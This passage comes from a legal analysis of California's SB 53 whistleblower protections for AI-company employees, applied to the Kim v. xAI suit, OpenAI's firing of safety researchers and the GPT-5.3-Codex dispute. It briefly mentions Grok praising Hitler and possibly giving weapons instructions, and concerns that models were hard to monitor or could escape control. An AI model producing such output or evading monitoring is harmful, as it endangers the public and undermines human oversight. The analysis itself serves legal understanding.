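Even with the order, the company may still dismiss her for unrelated conduct, and it will say that copying the files was unrelated. The judge would therefore have to take an early view on the central question of the case, with much less evidence than a jury would have. A company might also object to restoring her access to its models and code. The words "just and proper" seem to allow a judge to order pay and continued vesting of her shares without full access.

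Employees not covered by section 1107.1 can seek similar early relief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companion provisions to section 1102.5 make it available to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

### Damages

SB 53 provides for injunctions and lawyers' fees but does not mention damages. Luskin noted that it also omits back pay and the restoration of benefits, which whistleblower statutes usually include. She expected litigation over what employees can recover. Greenberg Traurig told employers that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that they can seek damages, because it reads SB 53 as applying the Labor Code's existing remedies to the new claim.

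The structure of the Labor Code gives Luskin's doubt some support. In *Lawson*, Kruger traced the right to damages under section 1102.5 to section 1105, a 1937 provision. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1105* (2023), section 1105 preserves an employee's right to recover damages for "a violation of this chapter". That chapter is Chapter 5, but the California Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower sections in a new Chapter 5.1, so section 1105 does not literally apply to them.

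A court could still allow damages. Section 1105 does not expressly grant them but provides that nothing in the chapter prevents an employee from recovering them, as if the right already existed. A judge could assume the same about Chapter 5.1. The Legislature's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would support that reading, as would the detailed rules on the burden of proof, which would be odd for a claim that could never lead to compensation.

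The problem is mostly theoretical for the engineer, because her report also disclosed a violation of law. She can recover damages under section 1102.5 and bring the judge-made claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 | Wrongful discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty paid to the employee | None listed | Up to $10,000 per violation | None |
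| Lawyers' fees if she wins | Yes | Yes | Not from the tort itself |
| Early order on "reasonable cause" | Yes | Yes | No |

A covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law is in a worse position, because she cannot rely on section 1102.5. If the company fires her, she can argue that the dismissal violates the public policy behind section 1107.1 and claim damages for wrongful discharge. If it demotes her or takes away her projects, her claim for damages is less certain, because that tort developed mainly for dismissals. At worst, she could win and receive only an injunction and her lawyers' fees.

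Where damages are available, they can be large. Smith lists back pay, lost benefits, future earnings if reinstatement is impractical, and compensation for emotional distress. Punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud.

Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year and had $1.8 million in shares that would vest in equal parts over the next three years. She finds a new job after nine months, at $300,000 a year plus $200,000 in shares, and her case goes to trial two years after her dismissal. By then she has received $625,000 from her new employer, but would have received $2 million from her old one, so she has lost $1,375,000. She will lose another $500,000 in the third year, for a total of $1,875,000, of which only $525,000 is salary.

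Unvested shares therefore make up most of her claim, and they are the hardest part to value because shares in a private company have no daily market price and may rise or fall a great deal before trial. Kim's lawyers alleged that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, and left the amount to be decided at trial.

The civil penalty is small beside such sums. Section 1102.5, as published by FindLaw, caps it at $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. That is about half of one percent of the engineer's loss, and 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI calls the penalty "meagre" and thinks any real deterrence would have to come from elsewhere, such as an employee's own lawsuit.

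### Lawyers' fees

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers. But under Section 1107.1(f), a judge may order the company to pay the employee's reasonable legal fees if she wins, and nothing in the section lets the company collect its fees from her if she loses. Lawyers call this one-way fee-shifting.

The engineer has just lost her income, so she probably cannot pay a lawyer by the hour for years. A lawyer might instead agree to work for a share of the winnings, often around 40 percent. In the example above, that share would be $750,000, and many lawyers would take the risk. But if she had found an equally good job after three months, her loss would be only $250,000 and the lawyer's share $100,000.

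Lampkin's trial judge valued his lawyers' work at $400,000. A lawyer on a 40 percent share would need a $1 million judgment to earn that much. Without fee-shifting, an employee who quickly finds another good job, as skilled AI engineers often do, has a claim worth little to a lawyer, however badly her employer behaved. With fee-shifting, a lawyer can take the smaller case and expect the company to pay the fees if the employee wins. The company also has a reason to settle early, because each month it fights may add to the fees it has to pay.

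California added fee awards to section 1102.5 in 2020. A state Senate report, quoted in Schweller's *California Passes Bill With Whistleblower-Friendly Anti-Retaliation Provisions* (2020), said the awards would help workers who could not afford a lawyer and would promote "private enforcement of the public interest". Critics objected that the awards would encourage employees to litigate instead of resolving disputes, but the Legislature was not convinced, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

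The lawyer still takes a considerable risk. In July 2025, the Court of Appeal reversed the whole $400,000 award to Lampkin. He had proved that his report was a contributing factor, but the court held that an employee who obtains no relief has not brought a "successful action", a phrase that also appears in section 1107.1(f). The court also reversed his $52,043.65 award for costs, such as court fees, and treated the county as the winner. A losing employee may therefore owe the other side's costs, though not its lawyers' fees.

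Employees who win are not guaranteed to recover all their legal fees either. *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, mentions another case against the county in which a judge properly cut a successful employee's fees by 30 percent for "unreasonable padding".

Since the same-decision defence can eliminate both the damages and the fee, a careful lawyer would ask the engineer about the laptop before anything else. Some lawyers would turn her down because of it, even if they believed the company had retaliated.

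### Deadlines and the 90-day presumption

SB 53 sets no deadline for suing. Smith says a claim under section 1102.5 must be filed within three years of the retaliation, under a general rule for rights created by statute. A court would probably apply the same rule to section 1107.1. A wrongful discharge claim must be filed within two years, so an employee who wants every available remedy would need to meet that shorter deadline.

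She could also complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces California's workplace laws. The deadline is one year. The Commissioner's staff investigate without a trial, and Schweller says they can seek an employee's reinstatement and usually act faster than courts. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists the retaliation laws the Commissioner enforces. The June 2026 version includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1.

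The omission may be an oversight, because SB 53 seems to anticipate agency proceedings. Its rules on early relief apply in "a civil action or administrative proceeding" and refer to a procedure for reviewing the Commissioner's citations. But its rule on the burden of proof mentions only civil actions, although the older rule it copies covers both. An employee who reported a violation can avoid the question by complaining under section 1102.5, but one who reported a danger that broke no law can't, and she might spend part of her year finding out whether the Commissioner will take her case.

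SB 497, a 2023 law, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The company fired the engineer 21 days after her report. Because that report is also protected under section 1102.5, she can use the presumption to help meet the contributing-factor test. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 497*, another law firm's summary, says the presumption makes an employee's initial case easier to establish.

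It is less clear whether an employee who relies on section 1107.1 alone can use the presumption. SB 497 put it in section 98.6, which, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024), covers conduct described in "Chapter 5 (commencing with Section 1101)". SB 53's sections are in Chapter 5.1, so they fall outside that reference, as they do section 1105.

But section 98.6 also forbids retaliation against employees for exercising "any rights afforded them", and it applies the presumption to protected activity "specified in this section". The Department of Industrial Relations describes these rights as rights under the Labor Code, which includes section 1107.1. That seems a reasonable basis for extending the presumption to SB 53, although the company would answer that the Legislature could easily have added Chapter 5.1 to the list.

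The dispute matters less when the timing is suspicious. If an employee is fired three weeks after reporting to the Attorney General, a jury may infer retaliation without any presumption. An employee fired after 80 days, with no messages suggesting a retaliatory motive, would need the presumption more.

### Arbitration

Many American employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. SB 53 does not prohibit such clauses for retaliation claims, which Luskin counts among its weaknesses. The law's ban on contracts that prevent protected disclosures probably does not cover arbitration clauses, because they still let an employee make a report and limit only where she can bring a claim afterwards.

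California has tried to limit these clauses through Section 432.6 of the Labor Code, which forbids employers to make a job conditional on waiving the right to sue in court over Labor Code violations. But according to the Department of Industrial Relations, a court has barred the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that rule against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. The federal act covers most private employment contracts and overrides state laws that single out arbitration for unfavourable treatment. A ban written into SB 53 would probably have been blocked too. Congress could remove the obstacle, and Luskin points to a pending federal bill on AI whistleblowers that would void arbitration agreements for their claims.

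An arbitrator would have to apply the same burdens of proof. The California Supreme Court has held that an employer who imposes arbitration must let the employee seek the same remedies as in court and must pay the costs unique to arbitration. The engineer could therefore still recover her salary, shares and lawyers' fees. But she would not have a jury, the hearing would normally be private, and a court could correct the arbitrator's legal errors only in rare cases.

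The engineer might also lose the quick injunction. California lets someone bound by an arbitration clause ask a judge for temporary relief, but generally only if the arbitrator's eventual award would otherwise be ineffectual. Section 1107.1(h) has no such condition, but it applies in "a civil action or administrative proceeding", and the company could argue that an arbitration is neither. If that argument succeeded, she would again face the difficulty that money can make up for lost pay, and would have to persuade the judge that an award two years later could not restore her place on a safety team.

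## The AI cases of 2026

In June 2026 an engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who do not appear to have sued. Neither dispute has brought section 1107.1 before a judge. The engineer lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and the researchers' dispute with OpenAI is largely about contact with outside groups, which the section does not protect.

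### Kim's complaint against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed his complaint in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. They also named SpaceX as a defendant because it had bought xAI in February and taken on its liabilities. The account below comes from the complaint, and xAI may dispute any of it.

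In December 2024 xAI promoted Kim to lead its research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim began to complain about safety that month, after xAI released an image generator for its chatbot, Grok. He told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned both men that Grok could give users workable instructions for bombs or biological weapons. He raised the danger again in July with Keiran Paster, who led a research team, and proposed testing Grok more rigorously for biological risk and training it to refuse dangerous questions. Ba responded to warnings like these by saying that "AI safety is useless".

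Kim was also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time, where he collected data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and continued the bias study. He concluded that Grok systematically discriminated against certain groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, and Ba received a copy. He later presented the findings to the head of legal and to Musk.

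On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk on the project. The following Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that Ba had no basis for firing him. Ba made Kim end the call, and a human resources representative took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Later that night, Hendrycks told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their work that week. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but got no reply.

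Kim's lawyers portray Musk as expecting proper safety testing and Ba as ignoring him. This account gives Ba a motive to retaliate, since Kim's reports showed Musk that Ba was not following his instructions. It may also matter for punitive damages, which an employee in California can win against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malicious conduct or approved it. Ba may well qualify, as a co-founder who ran part of the company.

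The complaint has two counts of retaliation and one each of wrongful discharge, unfair competition and breach of contract. Kim asks for a declaration that xAI's practices were unlawful, damages for lost pay and emotional distress, punitive damages, interest and legal fees. He does not specifically ask for his job back, or for any order about how xAI tests Grok. The declaration he wants would cover "the practices described in this complaint", which could in theory include the way xAI built its model, but the personal harm he describes is the loss of his job and pay.

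Kim now heads a think tank focused on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) that the suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to undress others digitally. Kim's lawyers point to that scandal as proof that he was right. The scandal will probably help him more with a jury than on the law, because his legal claim depends on what he reported and had reason to believe before September 2025.

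As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public answer from the defendants and no ruling. Kim has demanded a jury trial. If his contract contains an arbitration clause, xAI may try to move the case to arbitration before anyone examines its merits.

### Turning safety concerns into violations of law

Kim could not rely on SB 53, so his lawyers had to present his concerns as reports of illegal conduct, the only kind of report that section 1102.5 protects. A warning that a chatbot might help someone make anthrax is not obviously a report of illegal conduct.

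Kim's lawyers cite a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), for his weapons warnings. It forbids giving someone information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime. Kim argues that Grok would give such information to users who xAI "knew or had reason to know" were planning violence. But the statute requires actual knowledge, and a company with a very large number of users rarely knows what one of them is planning. Kim does not have to prove that xAI committed the crime, but xAI could argue that no reasonable engineer would have thought it had, and that he was warning about what Grok might do rather than reporting something it had done.

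They cite section 11549.63 of California's Government Code for the reports about bias. The passage they quote declares that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and it calls for "proactive guardrails" against dangers that include bioterrorism. This closely fits Kim's concerns, but it reads like a statement of principle, and it is hard to see how a private company could violate it. It may help more with the wrongful discharge claim, which depends on whether the dismissal violated a public policy that the Legislature has expressed.

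Kim's strongest argument probably rests on consumer protection law. California forbids businesses from advertising qualities their products lack, and Kim says he believed xAI was misleading the public by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. That would be a violation already under way, and his written report on bias would be evidence of it. However, his lawyers say only that he believed the public was being deceived, and don't describe a conversation in which he raised it. He may not need to have done so, because section 1102.5 protects employees who report information that discloses a violation, even if they don't name the law.

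It should not matter that Ba already knew about many of Grok's faults. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows of the violation.

Kim's lawyers allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. This is the complaint's plainest accusation of lawbreaking, but it is of little direct use to Kim, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of American federal, state and local law, and his lawyers do not allege that he reported the episode to anyone. It may still help to show Ba's attitude to people who insisted on testing.

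Kim's account of the firing is stronger than his account of the illegality. He met Musk on a Friday and lost his job the following Monday. Hendrycks, who advised xAI and says he heard Ba's reasons change, is a potential witness. If the jury accepts that Kim's reports contributed to the firing, xAI will need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for independent reasons. "Not working out" is weak evidence of that, because the project Ba was talking about had produced the reports. But xAI has not yet given its version, and it might have evidence of poor performance that a plaintiff's complaint would leave out.

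### The same facts under SB 53

If xAI had fired Kim in September 2026 instead, after the same series of reports over the preceding year, Section 1107.1 would have been in force, and xAI would probably have counted as a frontier developer.

| Report | Recipients | Would section 1107.1 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| December: too few resources for safety | Hendrycks, Ba | Probably not. It identifies no specific danger, and Kim was running research tools |
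| January: Grok could help with bombs or bioweapons | Hendrycks, Ba | Bioweapons could qualify, but Kim was probably not yet a covered employee |
| July: the same danger, with proposals for tests and refusals | Paster | Perhaps, if Kim had already joined the safety team and Paster had authority to act |
| August and September: Grok discriminates by race | Legal department, Ba, Musk and others | No. Discrimination is not a catastrophic risk |

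The timing would be a serious problem for him. His warnings about bioweapons come closest to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the reports he made just before his dismissal were about racial bias, so his best evidence of retaliation concerns reports that section 1107.1 doesn't cover. He would have to persuade a jury that the July warning, made roughly two months earlier, also contributed to his dismissal. He could point out that Ba had brushed aside the risk of Grok helping to make anthrax, and that by September his job combined both kinds of work. But the "safety project" that Ba mentioned seems to have been the bias study.

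Kim's choice of whom to warn could also cause problems. Ba and Musk had authority over Kim, so warnings to them would count. Hendrycks was an adviser and may have been neither Kim's superior nor a covered employee. Warnings to Paster would count only if he had authority over Kim or was a covered employee who could investigate or fix the problem. An engineer's report to a sympathetic colleague may therefore not count under the statute.

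SB 53 would help Kim most if xAI's framework had promised the biological tests he wanted. The July complaint would then have been a report that the company was breaking state law, and sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 could both protect it. His lawyers would no longer need to stretch a criminal statute about explosives. The bias reports would still depend on consumer law, because SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk.

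He might also have obtained an early court order putting him back on the payroll, but only if he had acted quickly. He sued almost nine months after his dismissal, and by then, his lawyers say, most of the safety team had left xAI. A judge considering the effect on other covered employees would have found few of them still there. He could have sought similar early relief under the older law but did not.

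### The OpenAI dismissals

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

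OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publicly describe them. It did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

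The day before, the researchers had published a four-page letter to three bodies that advise OpenAI or oversee its safety work, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported, relaying TechCrunch. They denied leaking to the press their concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor, and denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. They worried that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's work. They urged the company to keep its models monitorable and to honour its commitment to let outside evaluators work inside it.

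Each also described being given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said the reason she was given involved an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, writing with Karl Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, added that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. The article is an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers,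 and it takes the researchers' side.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

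Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, because people use them to hide leaks but security-conscious people also use them for ordinary conversations. They also destroy the evidence that could settle the matter. If OpenAI's rules required staff to preserve work messages, it might have a good reason for dismissal whatever the messages contained.

### Would the researchers have a claim?

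All three probably have a decent argument that they were covered employees. Investigating an incident like the Hugging Face attack, or preserving the ability to monitor models, closely fits SB 53's definition. Wang's argument depends on what she managed for the safety team.

The bigger problem is who received the reports, because section 1107.1 does not protect reports to outside groups such as METR and Redwood. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), made this point about California law as a whole. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said this did not make the firings right, and that he would withhold judgment until more facts came out.

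The researchers' own explanations, even if completely true, do not give them a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. If OpenAI fired Korbak for being too open with METR, it punished him for communications that the statute does not protect, even though OpenAI itself had brought METR in.

They would need to identify a report to a permitted recipient and evidence that it contributed to the firing. Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment across several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans. If he told an executive in those conversations that OpenAI was breaking its framework, he made a protected disclosure. If he only argued for a new commitment, he probably did not, because he was proposing a policy and not reporting a violation or a specific danger. Korbak may have told his managers about failures he found while investigating the Hugging Face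 attack, which would be a better basis for a claim than anything he told METR. Their open letter cannot be the report that led to the firing, because OpenAI fired them before they wrote it.

If the researchers had made protected reports, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed each of them anyway. Citing "breach of trust" would not be enough. OpenAI would have to produce its rules, say what each researcher did, and show how it had treated other staff who did the same. If Wang's account is accurate, her dismissal looks the hardest to defend, because she reported a mistake that OpenAI's own IT error made possible. A dismissal for a proven leak of model designs would be much easier to defend. Without a protected report, OpenAI does not have to prove any of this and can keep its evidence private.

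Attorney General Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI around the time of the firings. If Korbak had sent the same material to Bonta's office, with reasonable cause to believe that it disclosed a violation of SB 53, the law would have protected him. Instead, he dealt with the evaluator that OpenAI itself had chosen for the investigation, which most people would probably consider more loyal.

Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to outsiders is reasonable in general, because broad protection could let an employee hand a company's designs to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But the Legislature could protect the narrower class of disclosures made to an evaluator that the company has appointed, about the subject of the evaluation. The company would already have agreed to let the evaluator see sensitive material, and could bind it to secrecy by contract. Koch and his co-authors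 point out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nothing about it suggests that an employee could enforce it.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November.

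A plaintiff's lawyer would ask much the same questions after filing suit, and a judge could order the company to answer them. A letter from members of Congress cannot compel answers, but it costs the researchers nothing and does not require them to show that they made a protected disclosure.

The letter also described an episode, reported by *The New York Times*, that fits section 1107.1 better than the firings do. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of an earlier reply to Casar.

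Executives plainly have authority over employees. If the two had safety jobs, and reasonable cause to believe that the lack of monitoring violated OpenAI's framework or could let a model escape control with catastrophic results, SB 53 protected what they said. If either was among the three researchers, or if OpenAI punished them in some other way, they could have a strong claim.

### Other disputes

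OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive in January 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to concerns she had raised. Harm from sexual conversations with a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so section 1107.1 would not protect her objection even if it were the reason for the firing. Under section 1102.5, she would have to connect the feature to a violation of law, perhaps of a law that protects children.

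A video on the page for CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) is about testimony by an Anthropic whistleblower who warned about AI. Testifying is safer than going to the press for a California employee, because section 1102.5 can protect testimony that discloses a violation. Protection is less certain for a witness who tells Congress about a danger that breaks no law, because section 1107.1 may not treat Congress as a permitted recipient.

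### Who goes to court

Of these people, only Kim appears to have sued. A suit was more attractive for him than for the OpenAI researchers because he had complained to his own bosses, had a potential witness from inside the company, and says that xAI gave him shifting reasons. He also had unvested shares to recover in a company whose new owner was, according to his lawyers, preparing the largest stock market listing in history. Since he now runs a think tank, he may also worry less than most engineers that a lawsuit will put off his next employer.

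The researchers have plenty of time to follow him. If they lost their jobs around 1 October 2026, they can sue under section 1102.5 until about October 2029, so the lack of a public lawsuit after two months is little evidence that they won't. They might also have settled privately or gone to arbitration, and the public might never hear of either.

They got attention without a lawsuit. Their letter appeared a week after the first news report, and three weeks later twenty members of Congress had taken up the matter. They asked in the letter for continued access for outside evaluators and for models that people can monitor, and a court deciding a retaliation claim would be unlikely to order either. Someone whose main concern is how the company behaves may reasonably prefer publicity to a lawsuit, at least at first. But publicity does not replace a lost salary, and it works best for people whose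 dismissal is already news.

Section 1102.5 will probably remain the main statute for such suits, even as more of them concern events after January 2026, because it covers every employee. Section 1107.1 matters most to a safety employee who loses her job for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. No case like that seems to have become public in the section's first eleven months. Companies may not be punishing such reports, employees may not be making them, or the disputes may be ending privately. With so few companies and so little time, there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

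## What an employee's suit does and does not enforce

If a jury hears the first case under section 1107.1 and finds for the employee, she might get her job back, her lawyers' fees and perhaps damages. But the model she complained about would stay on the market, and the company's framework would stay as it was. The verdict would not establish that the company had broken SB 53, because the jury would have decided only that she had reasonable cause for her report and that the company punished her for making it.

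The Institute for Law & AI describes the whistleblower provisions as an enforcement mechanism for SB 53's transparency duties. They can work that way if an employee's report leads the Attorney General to act, but the employee's own lawsuit enforces only the right to make the report.

### Two invented companies

Alder, a hypothetical large developer, promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. In May it releases a model without the tests because a competitor is about to launch. A safety researcher complains to her manager, who thanks her and agrees that the tests should have happened but takes no action, and nobody loses a job, a project or a bonus.

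Birch makes the same promise and keeps it. Its security department arranges the tests under a contract that few people have seen, but nobody fills in the entry for outside testing on the release checklist. A researcher notices the blank entry, asks two colleagues, who don't know of any tests, and reports the company to the Attorney General. Birch fires her for making the report.

Alder has broken a safety duty, but its researcher has no retaliation claim. She can call the Attorney General's hotline, and he can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If he decides not to, SB 53 gives her no way to sue over the missing tests. Birch has broken no safety duty, so the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under section 22757.15. But its researcher can sue for retaliation, and she should win, because a reasonable person with her information would have made the same mistake.

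Birch might also pay more than Alder. The engineer in the earlier example lost $1,875,000 in pay and shares, which is more than the maximum penalty for a single breach of a safety duty. A cautious company lawyer could therefore advise the company to let employees complain, never punish them for it, and decide separately whether to act on their complaints. A company that followed this advice would face no retaliation claims, even if it often ignored its framework.

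If Birch had in fact skipped the tests, the researcher would have the same claim and remedies. The breach would help her prove her case by making her belief look more reasonable and giving Birch a stronger motive to silence her. But the jury could find for her without deciding whether Birch broke its promise. If the Attorney General later sued over the tests, he would normally have to prove the breach from the beginning.

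It makes sense to keep the two questions separate because few people would report anything if they had to prove a breach. The researcher would need technical records that the company controls, and she would lose if she had made an honest mistake. The Legislature could have protected employees without requiring that proof and also let them sue over the breach itself, but it gave that power only to the Attorney General.

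### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. If that is true, OpenAI's position in February 2026 resembled Alder's. Nobody has publicly alleged that OpenAI punished an employee for objecting to the release.

The facts were harder to judge than Alder's. In the model's system card, the safety report published with it, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity, but was treating it as high-risk as a precaution. The safeguards it described were meant to stop people from misusing the model, whereas the Midas Project's complaint concerned what the model might do by itself.

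OpenAI's defence rested on its belief that the model could not work independently for long periods. Nolan reported that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the framework's wording didn't seem ambiguous to him.

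SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI may therefore also have had to publish an amended framework if the reading it set out in the system card changed the rule, but not if it only clarified what the framework had always meant.

Only a case brought by the Attorney General could have put these questions directly before a judge, and no public enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. In September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law as well as investigating the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell whether Bonta's office looked into GPT-5.3-Codex and agreed with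 OpenAI, is still looking, or never started, because the office won't confirm or deny investigations.

Suppose OpenAI had fired a safety researcher for telling Bonta's office that the release broke the framework. She would have had to show that her reading of the framework was reasonable, and she could have pointed out that a watchdog and a lawyer for one of the law's sponsors had read it the same way. OpenAI's concession that the wording was "ambiguous" would help the company in a penalty case, where the Attorney General must prove a breach, but hurt it in a retaliation case. A promise so vague that it committed OpenAI to nothing would help neither her nor the Attorney General. She could have won without any court choosing between the two readings, and OpenAI could have applied its own reading to the next model.

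The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If they found a way to sue, a jury could likewise decide whether the company did so without considering whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Bonta's November lawsuit targets OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). A court would not normally consider that argument in a retaliation case.

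### The duties in section 1107.1 itself

Alder's researcher may still have something to sue over, because section 1107.1 also bans contracts that block protected disclosures, requires a notice of rights and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A large developer must send each person who uses the channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses of wrongdoing.

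The Attorney General cannot use SB 53's $1 million penalty to enforce these duties. Section 22757.15 applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not to violations of the Labor Code. Private lawsuits would therefore matter more here than they do for the safety duties. No court appears to have decided whether an employee can bring one without having suffered retaliation, so the answer has to come from the statute's text.

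The text of the California statute gives some support to an employee who sues over something other than retaliation. It authorises legal fees for a plaintiff who brings a successful action "for a violation of this section", without limiting this to retaliation. It also lets covered employees ask for an early court order when there is reasonable cause to believe that "a violation" has occurred. But the provision on early orders also refers to "the claim of the retaliation", and the rule on the burden of proof is written as if the company took some action against the employee.

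Section 1107.1 also does not expressly authorize employees to sue. California courts look for clear signs that the Legislature meant to create a right to sue. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), for example, the state Supreme Court held that employees could not sue directly under the Labor Code section that protects their tips. The signs are clear for retaliation, because the detailed rules on proof would otherwise have no purpose, but weaker for the notice and anonymous channel requirements.

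Her best case would probably be over a contract. If her employment agreement forbids her to contact the Attorney General about safety, the company broke the law by entering into it, and she has an obvious interest in having a judge strike out the clause. She would recover little or no money, since she has lost no pay, but the fee provision could cover her lawyer's fees.

Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee", so a company might argue that it does not protect someone who, after her last day, signs an exit agreement like those OpenAI used in 2024. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because dismissed employees are also former employees by the time they sue, and the act would protect hardly anyone from dismissal if it excluded them.

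### PAGA

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) may offer another route. Since 2004 it has let employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf when an employer violates the Labor Code. PAGA applies to the whole code, so it avoids the chapter-number problem that affects damages and the 90-day presumption. If the code sets no penalty for a violation, the PAGA penalty is generally $100 per affected employee per pay period.

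The Legislature put the safety duties in the Business and Professions Code, which PAGA does not cover. So an employee can't use PAGA to penalise a company for skipping a promised test. She might be able to use it if the company has no anonymous reporting channel.

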